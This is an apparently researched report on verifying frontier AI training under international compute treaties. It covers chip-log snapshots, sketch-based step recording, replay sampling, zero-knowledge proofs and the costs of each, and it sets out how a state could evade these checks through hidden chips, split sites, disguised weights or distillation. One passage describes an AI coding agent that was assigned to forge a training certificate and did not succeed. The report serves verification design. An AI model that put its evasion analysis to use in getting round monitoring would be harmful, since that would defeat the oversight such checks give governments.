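Suppose a row has the weights 4, 1 and 2, and the only direction is (2, 3, 5). (Real directions have length 1, but whole numbers are easier to follow.) The sketch is 4 × 2 + 1 × 3 + 2 × 5 = 21. If the Prover raises the first weight by 1, the sketch becomes 23. To bring it back to 21, the Prover has to change another weight, for instance by lowering the second by two-thirds.

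Each further direction adds another equation that the change must satisfy. If Q holds l directions and δ is the change to a row, the change escapes the sketch only if

δQ = 0

The directions are random, so any l weights from the same row almost certainly have linearly independent effects on the sketch. To escape detection, a change must therefore alter at least l + 1 weights in every row it touches, so that their effects can cancel out. With 41 directions for a row of 4,096 weights, it must alter at least 42.

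This matters because a replay compares only the sketch of the weights, the full optimizer state and one weight chosen at random. The more weights a change touches, the more likely that random weight is to expose it. For a change that affects only the weights, Liu and Sharma prove that

chance of escaping one step ≤ 1 − p × G/N

plus a negligible chance of breaking the cryptography. Here p is the chance that the recorder replays the step, G is the smallest number of weights the change must touch, and N is the number of weights in the model.

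For a large model, this guarantee is very weak. If p is 1 percent and a Prover changes 42 of 2.02 billion weights, the formula guarantees a detection chance of about one in 5 billion. The overall limit for a run with many invalid steps has to allow for this worst case, so it provides little assurance against a careful forger.

Ordinary cheating is much easier to catch. Training on undeclared data changes the gradients and normally the optimizer state too, so replaying that step should expose it. If the recorder replays 1 percent of steps, a Prover that falsifies 300 steps escapes with probability 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5 percent.

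Liu and Sharma also tried to defeat the sketch, whose directions are public. They altered a model with 100 million weights so that its predictions changed on some chosen texts but stayed the same on others. In one version of the attack, they allowed only changes that the sketch shouldn't register. The sketch still detected all the altered models they reported. Reducing the error in the sketch made it harder to change the chosen predictions without changing the others.

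The sketch would not have changed in that version if the arithmetic were exact, so rounding errors probably revealed the changes. A Verifier using different hardware might have to tolerate rounding errors of that size. The experiment is encouraging, but a state would have far more time to look for a better attack.

### Tests on small clusters

The test models had 100 million to 2.02 billion weights. In the sharded tests on two NVIDIA H100 GPUs, which included the largest model, recording every step and replaying 1 percent took up to 1.19 times the normal running time and 1.11 times the memory. At that rate, a 30-day run would take almost 36 days. Copying the optimizer state out of the GPU and writing the record took most of the extra time.

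Checking a certificate takes much less equipment. The checker reads it as a stream on one processor core, and the memory needed doesn't grow with the length of the run. But the checker also needs the starting weights, the starting optimizer state and the final model, so this check too would have to happen on a trusted cluster.

When Liu and Sharma added, removed or replaced training sequences, the detection rates closely matched their calculations. They spread these changes evenly over the run, so there were many chances to catch them. A Prover could instead put all its undeclared examples into one large batch, where the chance of a replay is only 1 percent. The method is therefore better suited to catching long stretches of undeclared training than to enforcing a ban on a few documents.

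The test also used only two GPUs, while a large cluster has thousands. Liu and Sharma found that the overhead grew steadily with model size, but that doesn't show how well the recorder would work with many servers, frequent crashes and several ways of splitting the model. For reinforcement learning, the certificate also wouldn't show that the declared model had generated the answers used in training.

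### Whether the recorder can be trusted

The recorder runs on the Prover's machine, selects the steps to replay and checks the results, so a Prover that could imitate the recorder could certify any run.

To make this difficult, Liu and Sharma use white-box cryptography, which scrambles a program so that its owner shouldn't be able to extract the secret keys, even by reading every instruction. They call its resistance to forgery an engineering assumption and don't claim that the software is completely secure. The software also shares a running Python environment with the trainer's code, and its safeguards against interference from that code are only a best effort.

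Instead of a professional security audit, they asked an AI coding agent, Kimi K3, to work out how the recorder operates and forge a certificate. It had not succeeded after eight hours. This test may be enough for a research website, where a cheat gains little more than a better ranking, but a state could assign a large team and many agents to the task for months. A method that succeeds once might also work on every machine, because they all run the same kind of software, whereas a stolen chip key works for only one chip.

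A secure chip could do part of the recorder's job by keeping the signing key, drawing the random numbers and signing the records, much as the security processors in data-centre GPUs already sign reports about firmware. But the design would also have to ensure that the fingerprints came from the real weights. Computing sketches takes large matrix multiplications, for which a small security processor is too slow, so the GPU's main processor would have to do them under firmware that the Prover couldn't change.

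The result would resemble Shavit's logging firmware with a sketch added at every step. To forge a record, the Prover would have to defeat the chip and hide the damage from inspectors, which is much harder than unscrambling a program in private. Liu and Sharma haven't built such a version. Their alternative is a zero-knowledge virtual machine (zkVM), which runs a program and produces a cryptographic proof that it followed the program's instructions. With a zkVM, the program doesn't have to be secret, but they chose scrambled software for their working system because it is faster.

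### What a zero-knowledge proof establishes

With a zero-knowledge proof, the Prover could show the Verifier, for example, that it knows weights, an optimizer state and a batch that match given hashes, and that one step of the committed program turns them into a state with another given hash. The Verifier checks the proof and learns nothing else about the weights or the data. The Verifier doesn't need to trust the Prover's hardware or repeat the step.

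To produce the proof, the Prover turns the calculation into a very large set of equations and commits to all the intermediate values. Randomly chosen tests check whether these values satisfy the equations. If the proof system is sound, a Prover without a correct solution has only a negligible chance of passing.

Such a proof doesn't replace the rules on seeds and data order, which the Prover would still have to obey.

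### Why training is expensive to prove

Most proof systems work with whole numbers that wrap around at a large prime, a structure called a finite field. Arithmetic there is exact, which allows efficient shortcuts. Suppose the Prover says that multiplying matrices A and B gives C. Instead of repeating the multiplication, a checker can choose a random vector r and test whether

A(Br) = Cr

If C is wrong, it will almost certainly fail this test. For 4,096 by 4,096 matrices, the test takes about 50 million multiplications, compared with about 69 billion to compute C the ordinary way.

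GPUs round the floating-point numbers they use in training, so even a correctly computed C gives slightly different values on the two sides, and the exact test no longer works. *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* (Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang, 2026) explains that earlier systems avoid the problem by converting the model to whole-number arithmetic. Those systems' proofs therefore cover a slightly different calculation from the one a GPU normally does.

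That difference may be acceptable for inference, but in training, rounding differences grow from step to step, so the proven run would soon stop matching the hash in a chip's log. The Prover would have to train in the proof system's arithmetic from the beginning or prove every rounding operation. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate that proving one floating-point multiplication and addition takes about 90 equations, and a large run contains more than 10²⁴ such operations.

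Measured results are still far from that scale. Of the systems below, zkDL and VeriLoRA prove training, while ZKML and zkLLM prove inference.

| System | What it proves | Size of model | Time to make the proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| zkDL | One training update | 10 million weights | Under 1 second |
| VeriLoRA | One step of LoRA fine-tuning | 13 billion weights | About 250 seconds on an A100 |
| ZKML | One inference | 81 million weights | About an hour |
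| zkLLM | One inference pass | 13 billion weights | Under 15 minutes |

LoRA trains only a small set of added weights, so VeriLoRA's result is further from full training than a reader might assume from the model's size. Even with LoRA, proving 100,000 steps one after another would take about 289 days on one GPU. Several GPUs could share the work, but proving a full training step on a large batch would take much more computation.

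Baker and colleagues report an estimate that proving a training run takes about 500,000 times as much computation as the run itself. At that ratio, the proof for a run of 10²⁵ FLOP would take as much computation as 10,000 training runs the size of Grok 4's.

### Proving a sample of the run

Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues argue that the cost comes from the way earlier systems construct their proofs. Their own design combines commitments with network observations and proves only randomly chosen parts of the run:

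1. Before training, the Prover publishes a hash that covers a private specification of the training procedure, the dataset and the starting weights.
2. The auditor picks random examples from the committed dataset. The Prover trains on them for one step and proves that it followed the specification.
3. During training, the GPUs hash six intermediate results in each layer at every step and add these hashes to a chain. Devices between the servers separately hash the data that passes over the network.
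4. The auditor signs the end of the chain to freeze it, and only then reveals which parts to check.
5. The Prover repeats the selected calculations on its own GPUs. A zkVM proves that the inputs and results match the earlier hashes and, where relevant, the network record, and that the sampled results are correct.

The network record is important because every other hash comes from the Prover, which could invent a consistent set of hashes for training that never took place. In the stronger version, the auditor owns the devices that make this record. A weaker version uses programmable network cards with signed firmware. Operators could install these cards sooner, but a capable state might compromise them.

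In step 5, the zkVM checks a random sample of entries in a selected matrix, for example 4,605 of them, instead of repeating the whole calculation. If at least 1 percent of the entries are wrong, the chance of missing them all is at most 0.99⁴⁶⁰⁵, or about 1 in 10²⁰. But if a forger alters only one entry in 10,000, the check misses them all about 63 percent of the time. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues hope to replace this sampling with an algebraic test that tolerates rounding, but they list that as an open problem.

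The proofs could also include a running total of the compute used. If the total passed a limit the Prover declared at the start, the Prover could no longer produce a valid proof. The Verifier could thus enforce a compute limit on the declared run without seeing the model's design. For a treaty, this is more directly useful than a certificate of which texts a model trained on.

The design requires training that repeats bit for bit. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues report that this slowed a 7-billion-weight model on eight H100s by 1.6 to 8.2 percent. With tensor parallelism, the available repeatable settings reduce the bandwidth between GPUs by 64 to 89 percent. The estimated total training overhead for a 405-billion-weight model is about 2 to 10 percent, excluding the extra slowdown from tensor parallelism. This figure is a projection because no one has tested the full design.

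They expect a deployable proof of concept in about 36 months if work advances on 13 open problems. The riskiest is to prove the gradient calculation for a model with at least a million weights, which they say no one has done. This seems to conflict with their own account of zkDL and VeriLoRA, which prove gradient calculations in larger models. They may mean a proof of the GPU's actual floating-point arithmetic.

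The first version would cover only the initial training of dense models, which use all their weights for every token. It would leave out mixture-of-experts models, which include many leading models, as well as reinforcement learning, training across several data centres and traffic inside a server. For now, Cankaya would check sampled records on isolated machines, keeping zero-knowledge proofs as "plan B" in case they mature.

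### Faster proofs of inference

Proving that a finished model produced a certain answer is easier, and a recent system does it for a much larger model than those in the table. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) presents FlashProve, which lets a provider commit to a model's weights and later prove that an answer came from them. Pogorelec's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026) reports that one H100 can prove about 110 tokens a second for Llama 4 Maverick. This mixture-of-experts model uses about 17 billion of its 400 billion weights for each token.

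A FlashProve proof for a request of 1,024 tokens takes up about 19 megabytes, and an ordinary processor can check it in about 17 seconds. Producing the proof took about 72 times the GPU time of running the model normally, or 94 times under the heaviest load tested. *Anthropic Releases FlashProve* (Razzaq, 2026) notes that the proofs used 4-bit weights, while the normal runs used an 8-bit version. FlashProve can't yet handle requests longer than 1,024 tokens.

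These figures don't apply to training. FlashProve takes about 39 minutes to commit to a model's weights, but that commitment covers about 16 million requests because the weights stay the same. Training changes them at every step. Repeating the 39-minute procedure for 100,000 steps would take more than seven years on one machine, so a training system would need a much faster way to update the commitment. It would also have to prove that the gradients and optimizer updates were computed correctly.

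Even if proofs of training became as efficient as FlashProve, proving a whole run would take 70 to 95 times as much computation as the run itself, so sampling would still be necessary. Proving a random 0.1 percent of the steps would take 7 to 9.5 percent of the run's computation.

Cryptographic proofs also depend on the software that checks them. The FlashProve team used the proof assistant Lean to prove that its protocol rejects false statements. But Pogorelec reports that the team doesn't promise that the paper, the Lean version and the working program match, so people still have to compare them. Rival states would have to agree on a checking program and inspect it before relying on any proof.

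### Computation that the Prover never declares

A Prover could train a second model on machines without the recorder, and the certificate for the declared model would still pass, as would a zero-knowledge proof of every step in the declared run. The running total in Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues' design has the same limit because it adds up only declared steps. Proofs of inference can show that certain answers came from a declared model, but not that the chips ran nothing else.

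Snapshots taken by the chip's own firmware partly fill this gap, because they capture undeclared runs too. Commitments at every step and cryptographic proofs could make the Prover's explanation of a snapshot much harder to fake, but the Verifier would still need the chip's log to know that there was a snapshot to explain.

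## Storage, slowdown and the cost of checking

Logging adds overhead even if nobody cheats. Shavit names three ongoing sources: training pauses while chips record snapshots, the Prover has to store its records until inspectors have dealt with them, and replays take up computing power on the trusted cluster. He expects all three to grow in proportion to the Prover's total compute. No one has measured them for a working system, so the figures below are illustrative. They assume a single training run on 100,000 H100s, with each chip taking a snapshot every ten days on average.

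### Storing the snapshots

The hashes take almost no space. At 1.2 kilobytes per chip per year, all 100,000 chips would produce about 120 megabytes of hashes a year.

The copies of the memory need much more storage. If the firmware captures all 80 gigabytes each time, one chip produces 2.9 terabytes a year and 100,000 chips produce 292 petabytes (a petabyte is 1,000 terabytes). Cankaya and colleagues price a 28-terabyte hard disk at about €500 in early 2026, so the disks for one year would cost about €5.2 million. At the $30,000 per H100 that Baker and colleagues use, the chips cost $3 billion. The disks add about 0.2 percent to that cost, not counting servers, electricity and backups.

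Saving only the weights would take even less storage. In the earlier example of a model with 70 billion weights, each chip's shard took 137 megabytes. A year of those copies from 100,000 chips would fit on 18 disks. But capturing the whole memory protects better against decoys, and storage alone is not a strong reason to save only the weights.

Recording a data centre's external traffic can take more space than the snapshots. For 100,000 GPUs answering customers' requests, Cankaya and colleagues calculate 1,260 petabytes of records a year for the Prover and 200 petabytes of hashes for the Verifier. They estimate that the Prover's disks would cost €22.5 million, less than 1 percent of the cost of such a data centre. The estimate is deliberately pessimistic because it assumes that every token travels in its own 200-byte message and gets its own hash. Hashing more traffic at a time would save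 space, but the Prover would have to reproduce more of it whenever the Verifier challenged a hash. With one hash per month, for example, the Prover would have to recompute a month of work to answer a single challenge.

### Storing the checkpoints

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) counts 12 bytes per weight for a 32-bit copy of the weight and the two running averages kept by Adam, a common optimizer. A 16-bit copy for the calculations brings the total to 14 bytes, so a checkpoint of a model with a trillion weights takes 14 terabytes.

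The total storage depends on how often the trainer saves checkpoints. The developers of Ling-1T, a language model with a trillion weights, saved one every 48 minutes, according to *Every Activation Boosted* (2025). Over a 90-day run, that schedule would produce 2,700 checkpoints, which would take up 38 petabytes and require about €675,000 worth of disks. Saving after every 20-second step would take up 5,400 petabytes and cost about €97 million.

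Some developers already keep such records for their own purposes. *ByteCheckpoint* (2024) describes the checkpointing system of the Chinese company ByteDance, which keeps all checkpoint files so that engineers can trace problems later. Its storage system holds hundreds of petabytes and moves older files from fast solid-state drives to cheaper hard disks. An audit rule would mostly add requirements for such a company to hash the files and not delete them.

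The training text takes up little space by comparison. Ten trillion tokens at four bytes each come to 40 terabytes, about as much as three checkpoints.

Records that make replays exact can add to the storage needed. *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (Srivastava, Arora and Boneh, 2024) describes a method that records rounding decisions at every training step. For GPT-2, each step's record takes up less than a 140th of the space of the model's weights. But a trainer that saves the 2.78 gigabytes of weights only every 100 steps stores an average of 28 megabytes of weights per step, and the rounding records would add almost 20 more.

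### How long to keep the records

Cankaya and colleagues assume that the Prover keeps its records for as long as the agreement requires, or as long as it wants to be able to demonstrate compliance. The right period differs between snapshots and checkpoints.

Shavit's formula for the number of inspections counts only the snapshots from one monitoring period. The Prover could therefore delete the copies from unselected chips soon after each 30-day period without lowering the calculated chance of detection. It would then hold about 24 petabytes at a time instead of adding 292 petabytes a year. But inspectors could no longer apply better tests to old snapshots, or check a whistleblower's report about something that happened a year earlier. Keeping everything for five years would take 1,460 petabytes, or €26 million worth of disks at the same price, which seems reasonable for letting inspectors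 do both.

Developers may have to keep checkpoints for longer, because under Jia and colleagues' chain of trust, a developer that continues training an old model has to point to the record of how it made that model. If it has deleted the record, it can no longer show how it made the new model either.

The Prover could save space by keeping only some of its checkpoints. *Trusting What You Cannot See* allows for this by having the checker recompute the missing steps from the nearest earlier checkpoint. If the Prover keeps one checkpoint in ten, checking a random segment means recomputing 5.5 segments on average instead of one. Unless the arithmetic is exactly repeatable, the recomputed checkpoint's hash also won't match that of the deleted one, and the longer replay needs a wider tolerance.

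Choi and colleagues point out that the Verifier must have hardware that can reproduce parts of the original run, though not necessarily bit for bit. If an agreement requires records to be kept for a long time, the parties would therefore also have to preserve the software and probably some of the chips.

### Pausing the run

Together, the 100,000 chips take about 10,000 snapshots a day, or one every 8.6 seconds. In a synchronized run, the other chips may have to wait whenever one chip freezes for a snapshot.

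An H100 can send its host CPU about 64 gigabytes per second, so copying its 80 gigabytes of memory takes 1.25 seconds. If each of 10,000 daily copies halts the whole run, the run loses 12,500 seconds a day, or 14.5 percent of its time. If the run halts only while the chip reads its memory once, at 3.35 terabytes per second, each pause lasts 24 milliseconds and the loss falls to about 0.3 percent.

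Newer chips have more memory to copy. The table compares the H100 with NVIDIA's B300, which has 288 gigabytes of memory, reads it at 8 terabytes per second and can send 128 gigabytes per second to its host.

| For 100,000 chips | H100 | B300 |
|---|---|---|
| Full copies per year | 292 petabytes | 1,051 petabytes |
| Disks for one year of copies | €5.2 million | €18.8 million |
| Time lost if the run waits for every copy | 14.5% | 26% |
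| Time lost if the run waits for one read | 0.3% | 0.4% |

A B300 also does more than twice as much work as an H100, so the same training run would need fewer than half as many chips. This would more than halve the B300's figures.

The copying speeds are peak rates. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026) reports that moving one gigabyte of optimizer state from CPU memory to a GPU took about 60 milliseconds in training at Meta. That is about a quarter of the speed assumed for the H100. If copying in the other direction were equally slow, each snapshot would take 4.8 seconds and the run would lose more than half of every day.

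However, the 14.5 percent loss holds only if pauses never overlap. Salpekar and colleagues divide their GPUs into 10 to 20 groups, each with its own copy of the model, and the groups exchange gradients once per step. If chips in two groups freeze during the same step, their pauses can overlap. With ten groups and 20-second steps, the expected loss would be about 7 percent, which is still large.

#### Copying in the background

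The firmware could hash the memory during a short freeze, let training resume, and copy the data afterwards. The delay wouldn't help a cheater, because the hash is already fixed, but the data must stay unchanged until the copy is finished.

Salpekar and colleagues note that a GPU's weights and optimizer state stay the same until the update at the end of each step. A 20-second step usually leaves plenty of time to copy them, which takes 1.25 seconds. In about 6 percent of cases, the update would arrive before the copy finished, and the chip would have to delay it briefly. Together with the hashing, these delays would slow training by about 0.7 percent on average.

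That figure optimistically assumes that hashing is as fast as reading. To approach that speed, the firmware would have to divide the memory into blocks and hash many of them in parallel. Background copying also works less well for a full-memory snapshot, since activations and gradients change throughout the step. The chip would need spare memory to preserve their values, or would have to stay frozen for longer.

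#### Freezing all the chips together

If all 100,000 chips took their snapshots at the same moment, the run would pause for a negligible 1.25 seconds every ten days. Training could resume once the copies had reached the host CPUs' memory, although writing all 8 petabytes to disk would take more than 13 minutes even at the 10 terabytes per second that ByteDance's storage can handle.

It is hard to signal the chips to take snapshots at the same time without warning the Prover. Shavit's central server would have to send the signal through the Prover's network. Chips could instead derive the time from a shared secret number, but a Prover that extracted this number from one chip could predict when all the others would take snapshots. Shared timing also makes the evidence less reliable for short runs. If chips take a snapshot every ten days on average, a ten-day run has a 37 percent chance of leaving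 no snapshot on any chip. If the chips chose their times independently, a large run would almost certainly leave thousands of snapshots.

#### Copying less

Copying only the weight shard gives the shortest pauses. The shard is 137 megabytes and takes about 2 milliseconds to send, and 10,000 such pauses a day would add up to 21 seconds. But the firmware would need the location of the real weights.

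As a compromise, each snapshot could copy only one randomly chosen gigabyte of memory. If a hidden model occupied 10 of the 80 gigabytes, each snapshot would have a one in eight chance of copying part of it. Taking snapshots eight times as often would make up for the misses, and the chips would still copy only a tenth as much data as with full snapshots.

### What trainers already lose to checkpoints

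The Prover would save some checkpoints anyway, so that it could resume after a failure. Saving often takes time, but saving rarely means repeating more work after a crash. *Every Activation Boosted* calculates the minutes lost per day as

E = 1440C/s + Fs/2 + FA

Here C is the minutes each save takes, s is the minutes between saves, F is the failures per day, and A is the restart time. A day has 1,440 minutes, so the first term is the time spent saving. The second is the repeated work, since a failure comes on average halfway between two saves. The total is lowest when these two terms are equal, at s = √(2880C/F).

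Measured losses vary with the software:

- *From Detection to Recovery* (2026) reports that each save took 18 to 32 seconds in a run on 504 GPUs. With a save every 81.5 minutes, saving and repeated work together cost 1.82 percent of the time, close to the theoretical minimum of 1.72 percent.
- ByteDance's system paused a run on 8,960 GPUs for an average of 0.59 seconds per save. The model had 405 billion weights, and the full save took 51 seconds, nearly all of it in the background.
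- Salpekar and colleagues save every 100 steps, about every 33 minutes. Only one of the groups has to write the weights and optimizer state, since the others hold the same data. In earlier training on about 32,000 GPUs, recovery from checkpoints cost 3 to 5 percent of GPU time.

Saving checkpoints in the background doesn't always prevent them from slowing training. *DataStates-LLM* (2026) found that some earlier systems saved the parts of a checkpoint one after another, which could make them slower than stopping training to save. Its own design lets the next training step begin before a complete copy exists. *GoCkpt* (2025) spreads each save over several steps, and its faster version cut pauses by 86 to 99 percent compared with an already improved background method.

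Saving at every step is much harder. In a test by *Checkmate* (2025) with steps of 1.77 seconds, saving at every step made training 9.5 times slower, or 8.45 times slower when the saving ran in the background. Checkmate avoids most of this slowdown by copying the gradients from the network, so the GPUs don't have to save anything. *LayerCheck* (2026) brought the extra training time down to between 12 and 20 percent for small language models. Liu and Sharma's recorder, which fingerprints every step instead of saving it, increased training time by up to 19 percent.

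Audits don't need a checkpoint at every step, and trainers may come to want more checkpoints anyway, to recover from failures. Salpekar and colleagues expect a failure every 18 minutes on 100,000 GPUs. At that rate, and with pauses as short as ByteDance's, the formula gives an ideal interval of 36 seconds between checkpoints, less time than ByteDance's system takes to finish a save. However, a trainer that saves only for recovery can delete each checkpoint soon afterwards, while an auditor needs the whole series.

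### How many segments to replay

Suppose a fraction x of a run's segments is false, and every false segment fails its replay. The chance that k random replays all miss is (1 − x)ᵏ. For a detection chance of p, the Verifier needs

k ≥ ln(1 − p) / ln(1 − x)

If 10 percent of a run's 1,000 segments are false, a checker who picks segments at random needs 22 replays, or 2.2 percent of the run's compute, for a 90 percent chance of catching at least one. If only 1 percent are false, the same chance takes 230 replays, or 23 percent of the compute, though 205 are enough if the checker never picks the same segment twice. With repeats allowed, a 99 percent chance takes 459 replays. Deterrence may take far fewer. Cankaya assumes that a 10 percent chance of detection is enough, which would take 11 replays when 1 percent of segments are false.

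If false segments sometimes pass a replay, the Verifier has to multiply x by the chance that replaying a false segment exposes it. A test that catches only half of them needs 45 replays instead of 22.

The number of replays needed doesn't depend on the total number of segments, so dividing the run into more segments reduces the compute needed for checking. With 1,000 segments, 230 replays take 23 percent of the original run's compute. With 10,000, they take 2.3 percent, but the run needs more checkpoints. The table gives figures for a model with a trillion weights, assuming 1 percent of segments are false and the required confidence is 90 percent. The checking cluster has enough H100s to finish the replays in the time the original run took on 100,000 H100s.

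| Segments | Checkpoint storage | Price of disks | Compute to replay | Chips in the cluster | Price of chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 14 petabytes | €250,000 | 23% | 23,000 | $690 million |
| 10,000 | 140 petabytes | €2.5 million | 2.3% | 2,300 | $69 million |
| 100,000 | 1,400 petabytes | €25 million | 0.23% | 230 | $6.9 million |

Disks are so much cheaper than chips that the Prover should save far more often than recovery requires, but the time each save takes limits how often it can. Splitting a 90-day run into 100,000 segments would require a checkpoint every 78 seconds, and ByteDance's system took 51 seconds to save a model less than half this size. Each replay also takes time to start. Loading the 405-billion-weight model took more than two minutes, and Salpekar and colleagues found that the first step after a restart can take several minutes instead of the usual 20 seconds.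 A segment of only a few steps would take longer to prepare than to replay.

Shorter segments also let a cheater falsify less. One percent of 1,000 segments is ten, but a Prover that put all its undeclared training into one-thousandth of the run would need to falsify only one. If the run is divided into 100,000 segments, the same violation covers 100 of them, or 0.1 percent. Finding one of these with 90 percent confidence takes about 2,300 replays, which use 2.3 percent of the run's compute. The Verifier therefore has to decide how small a violation it wants to catch before it can set a budget.

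The trusted cluster could be smaller if the Prover produced extra checkpoints on request, as Shavit suggests. Choi and colleagues propose repeating such requests until the remaining segments are small enough to check. But the Prover would still have to retrain every chosen segment. It would also know by then which segment was under suspicion, giving a dishonest Prover a chance to prepare.

### Building and staffing the checks

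Inspectors are a small part of the budget. The earlier estimates for a worldwide limit of 10²⁶ FLOP ranged from 15 to 160 people.

The trusted cluster is a bigger obstacle than its price suggests. Fourteen terabytes of weights and optimizer state would fill the memory of 175 H100s before the cluster calculated anything, unless it replayed a few layers at a time. Each of Salpekar and colleagues' groups contains thousands of GPUs, so a cluster of a few hundred would have to divide the model differently, which adds to the rounding differences.

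Scher and Thiergart call mutually trusted computing infrastructure "a tall order", and Baker and colleagues describe building small clusters that both sides can physically secure as an open challenge. Using one cluster for many audits could spread the cost, but queues would delay results, and inspectors might not find a forbidden run until it had ended.

### How much overhead developers would accept

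Shavit argues that developers would comply much more readily if verification added 1 percent to their spending on training compute than if it added 20 percent. Governments could force companies to pay more, but he warns, citing the history of arms control, that the strictest possible verification may make states less likely to comply.

Epoch AI estimates that the compute used to train frontier models grows fivefold each year. At that rate, needing 20 percent more compute for the same result sets a developer back by about six weeks, while needing 1 percent more sets it back by about two days. If every competitor has the same overhead, none loses ground to the others. A high overhead would therefore do the most damage to an agreement that left out an important rival.

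In the illustrations, overhead depends more on the design than on the strictness of the check. Waiting for every memory copy and replaying 230 of 1,000 segments would take about 37 percent of the run's time and compute. Copying in the background and replaying 230 of 10,000 segments would take about 3 percent, with the same calculated chance of detecting false segments if 1 percent were false. Choi and colleagues' memorization tests would add 1.3 percent. Exact arithmetic or cryptographic proofs could raise the total again, and proofs covering the whole run could raise it far more.

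Shavit would further reduce the compute needed for checking by looking for less demanding tests that establish only a few properties of a run, and reserving replays for records that fail them. This would work best for violations that leave an obvious trace, so the Verifier would still need to replay some records at random.

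## What a cheater could still hide

Even if every log is accurate and the audit catches every forged transcript, a Prover could train on chips that keep no log, or gain capability without a run that breaks the rules. Writing for the AI Futures Project, Lifland (2026) argues in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* that nearly any limit on AI research can be evaded by doing the prohibited work on chips that no one monitors effectively.

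### Chips that keep no log

Estimates of how many chips a state could hide vary. The AI Futures Project's Plan A, a proposal for a US-China agreement, would move each country's known chips to sites that the other side can audit. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), at most 1.5 percent of China's chips would then be outside those sites. *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* (2026) reports that intelligence agencies' past estimates of hidden assets such as tanks and warheads had a median error of 15 percent. Chips are probably easier to count, but it would still be hard to rule out that 5 percent were in secret data centres.

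The difference matters a lot. Suppose China has a tenth of the 52 million H100-equivalents that the world may have by the end of 2026:

| Share hidden | H100-equivalents | Time for a run the size of Grok 4's, at a third of full speed |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5% | 78,000 | about 7 months |
| 5% | 260,000 | about 2 months |

At 700 watts each, 78,000 H100s would draw about 55 megawatts, not counting cooling. A single site of that size would be hard to hide, but a state could split the chips among several ordinary-looking data centres.

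Older chips are a smaller problem because each one does less work. An A100, from the generation before the H100, is about a third as fast, so a cheater would need about three to match one H100. But many older chips lack the security features that logging requires, and Baker and colleagues expect owners may have to replace insecure ones. External sensors or network taps could monitor some of these chips in the meantime.

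The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Summary* (2026) recommends tracking chips more than data centres, partly because many data centres don't train AI. But finding chips that are already hidden may depend on people. Baker and colleagues count whistleblower programmes, staff interviews and national intelligence as three of their six layers of verification. These three could be ready soonest, but how well they work depends on how many people know the secret and how loyal those people are. In *Is a pause enforceable?* (2026), Koopmanschap and Barten say that detecting hidden capacity is the determining problem for an agreement.

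### Runs below the threshold

A run below the size limit breaks no rule about size, and the Prover can declare it. If it breaks another rule, such as a ban on certain data, inspectors are unlikely to find it. The 771 yearly inspections in the earlier example have a 90 percent chance of catching a run of about 10²⁵ FLOP. The chance falls to 21 percent for a run a tenth as large and to 2 percent for one a hundredth as large.

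Permitted small runs could also undermine the limit, because researchers use them to find better algorithms. If better algorithms halved the compute needed each year, a capability that takes 10²⁶ FLOP today would take 1.25 × 10²⁵ after three years. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* therefore argues that a durable halt would have to cover algorithms and data as well as compute. The 2025 draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, describes its terms as technically sufficient if governments adopted them now, but similarly warns that new development methods will probably weaken them.

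Lowering the limit as algorithms improve would eventually make sampling impractical. At a tenth of the limit in the example, inspectors would have to examine almost 8 percent of the Prover's chips each year.

### Training across many small sites

Newer training methods let separate sites train their own copies of a model and combine them only occasionally, so the sites don't need fast links to each other.

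Suppose an agreement exempts sites with fewer than 1,000 chips, and a Prover connects 20 sites of 900 H100s each. Running at a third of full speed, these 18,000 chips could complete a run of 10²⁶ FLOP in about six months. If the slow connections between sites halved that speed, the run would take 13 months. Counting chips by owner instead of by site would close this loophole for a single owner, but several owners could still cooperate.

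If every site keeps a log, spreading the run across sites doesn't protect the Prover, but it complicates the transcript, because the Prover has to describe each site's copy and each time the sites combined them. For permitted runs across several data centres, a reader commenting on Cankaya's overview suggested a further check using network taps. The hash of any data leaving one data centre would have to match the hash of data arriving at another, so no data could go to an unmonitored site.

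### Short jobs between snapshots

A chip that takes a snapshot every ten days on average has a 90 percent chance of taking none on a given day. This doesn't help the Prover hide a large run, which leaves thousands of snapshots however it is scheduled.

Small jobs are easier to hide. Eight H100s working for one day have a 45 percent chance of leaving no snapshot. If the Prover owns 100,000 chips and inspectors examine 771 of them in a year, the inspectors have at most a 0.6 percent chance of finding a snapshot from this job. At a third of full speed, the eight chips could train a model with 30 billion weights on about 1.3 billion tokens in that day. That is far too little to create a leading model, but it could be enough to remove an existing model's safeguards or teach it a specialised skill.

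More frequent snapshots would help only slightly, because inspectors would still have to pick one of the eight chips. The Verifier would do better to test the models that the Prover uses or releases, and to rely on whistleblowers for those it keeps secret.

### Weights in disguise

Even a snapshot of the whole memory may not expose weights that the Prover has scrambled and passed off as something else, such as customers' encrypted data. Ten gigabytes of an H100's memory can hold 5 billion 16-bit weights, so a thousand chips that each hide that much could together hold a model with 5 trillion weights, which is larger than most.

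An agreement could require the Prover to reproduce the contents of every region of a captured memory from declared inputs. If the Prover couldn't reproduce a region, it would fail the check even if inspectors never worked out what was there. But an honest Prover would have to keep records of a lot of temporary data, and the requirement would be hard to reconcile with its customers' privacy.

Another option is to leave no room for hidden weights. The Verifier asks the chips to fill their spare memory with random data that both sides can generate, then requests pieces of it at short notice. A chip that has used the space for something else can't answer in time. *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* estimates that such a check would have to cover more than 99.99 percent of the memory in a rack. In a rack with 100 chips of 192 gigabytes each, the remaining 0.01 percent is 1.9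 gigabytes, enough for a model with about a billion weights.

### Capability without a large run

A Prover may not need to hide a large run if it can get the capability in another way, such as distillation, in which a small model is trained on a stronger one's answers. If the stronger model belongs to someone else, the Prover's logs record only a modest run on a large collection of text. The transcript includes that text but may not identify who or what wrote it. An agreement could require the Prover to declare any model that produced training data and count the compute used to train that model. This rule would be easy to enforce if the Prover had made both models, but much harder if it had collected the answers abroad.

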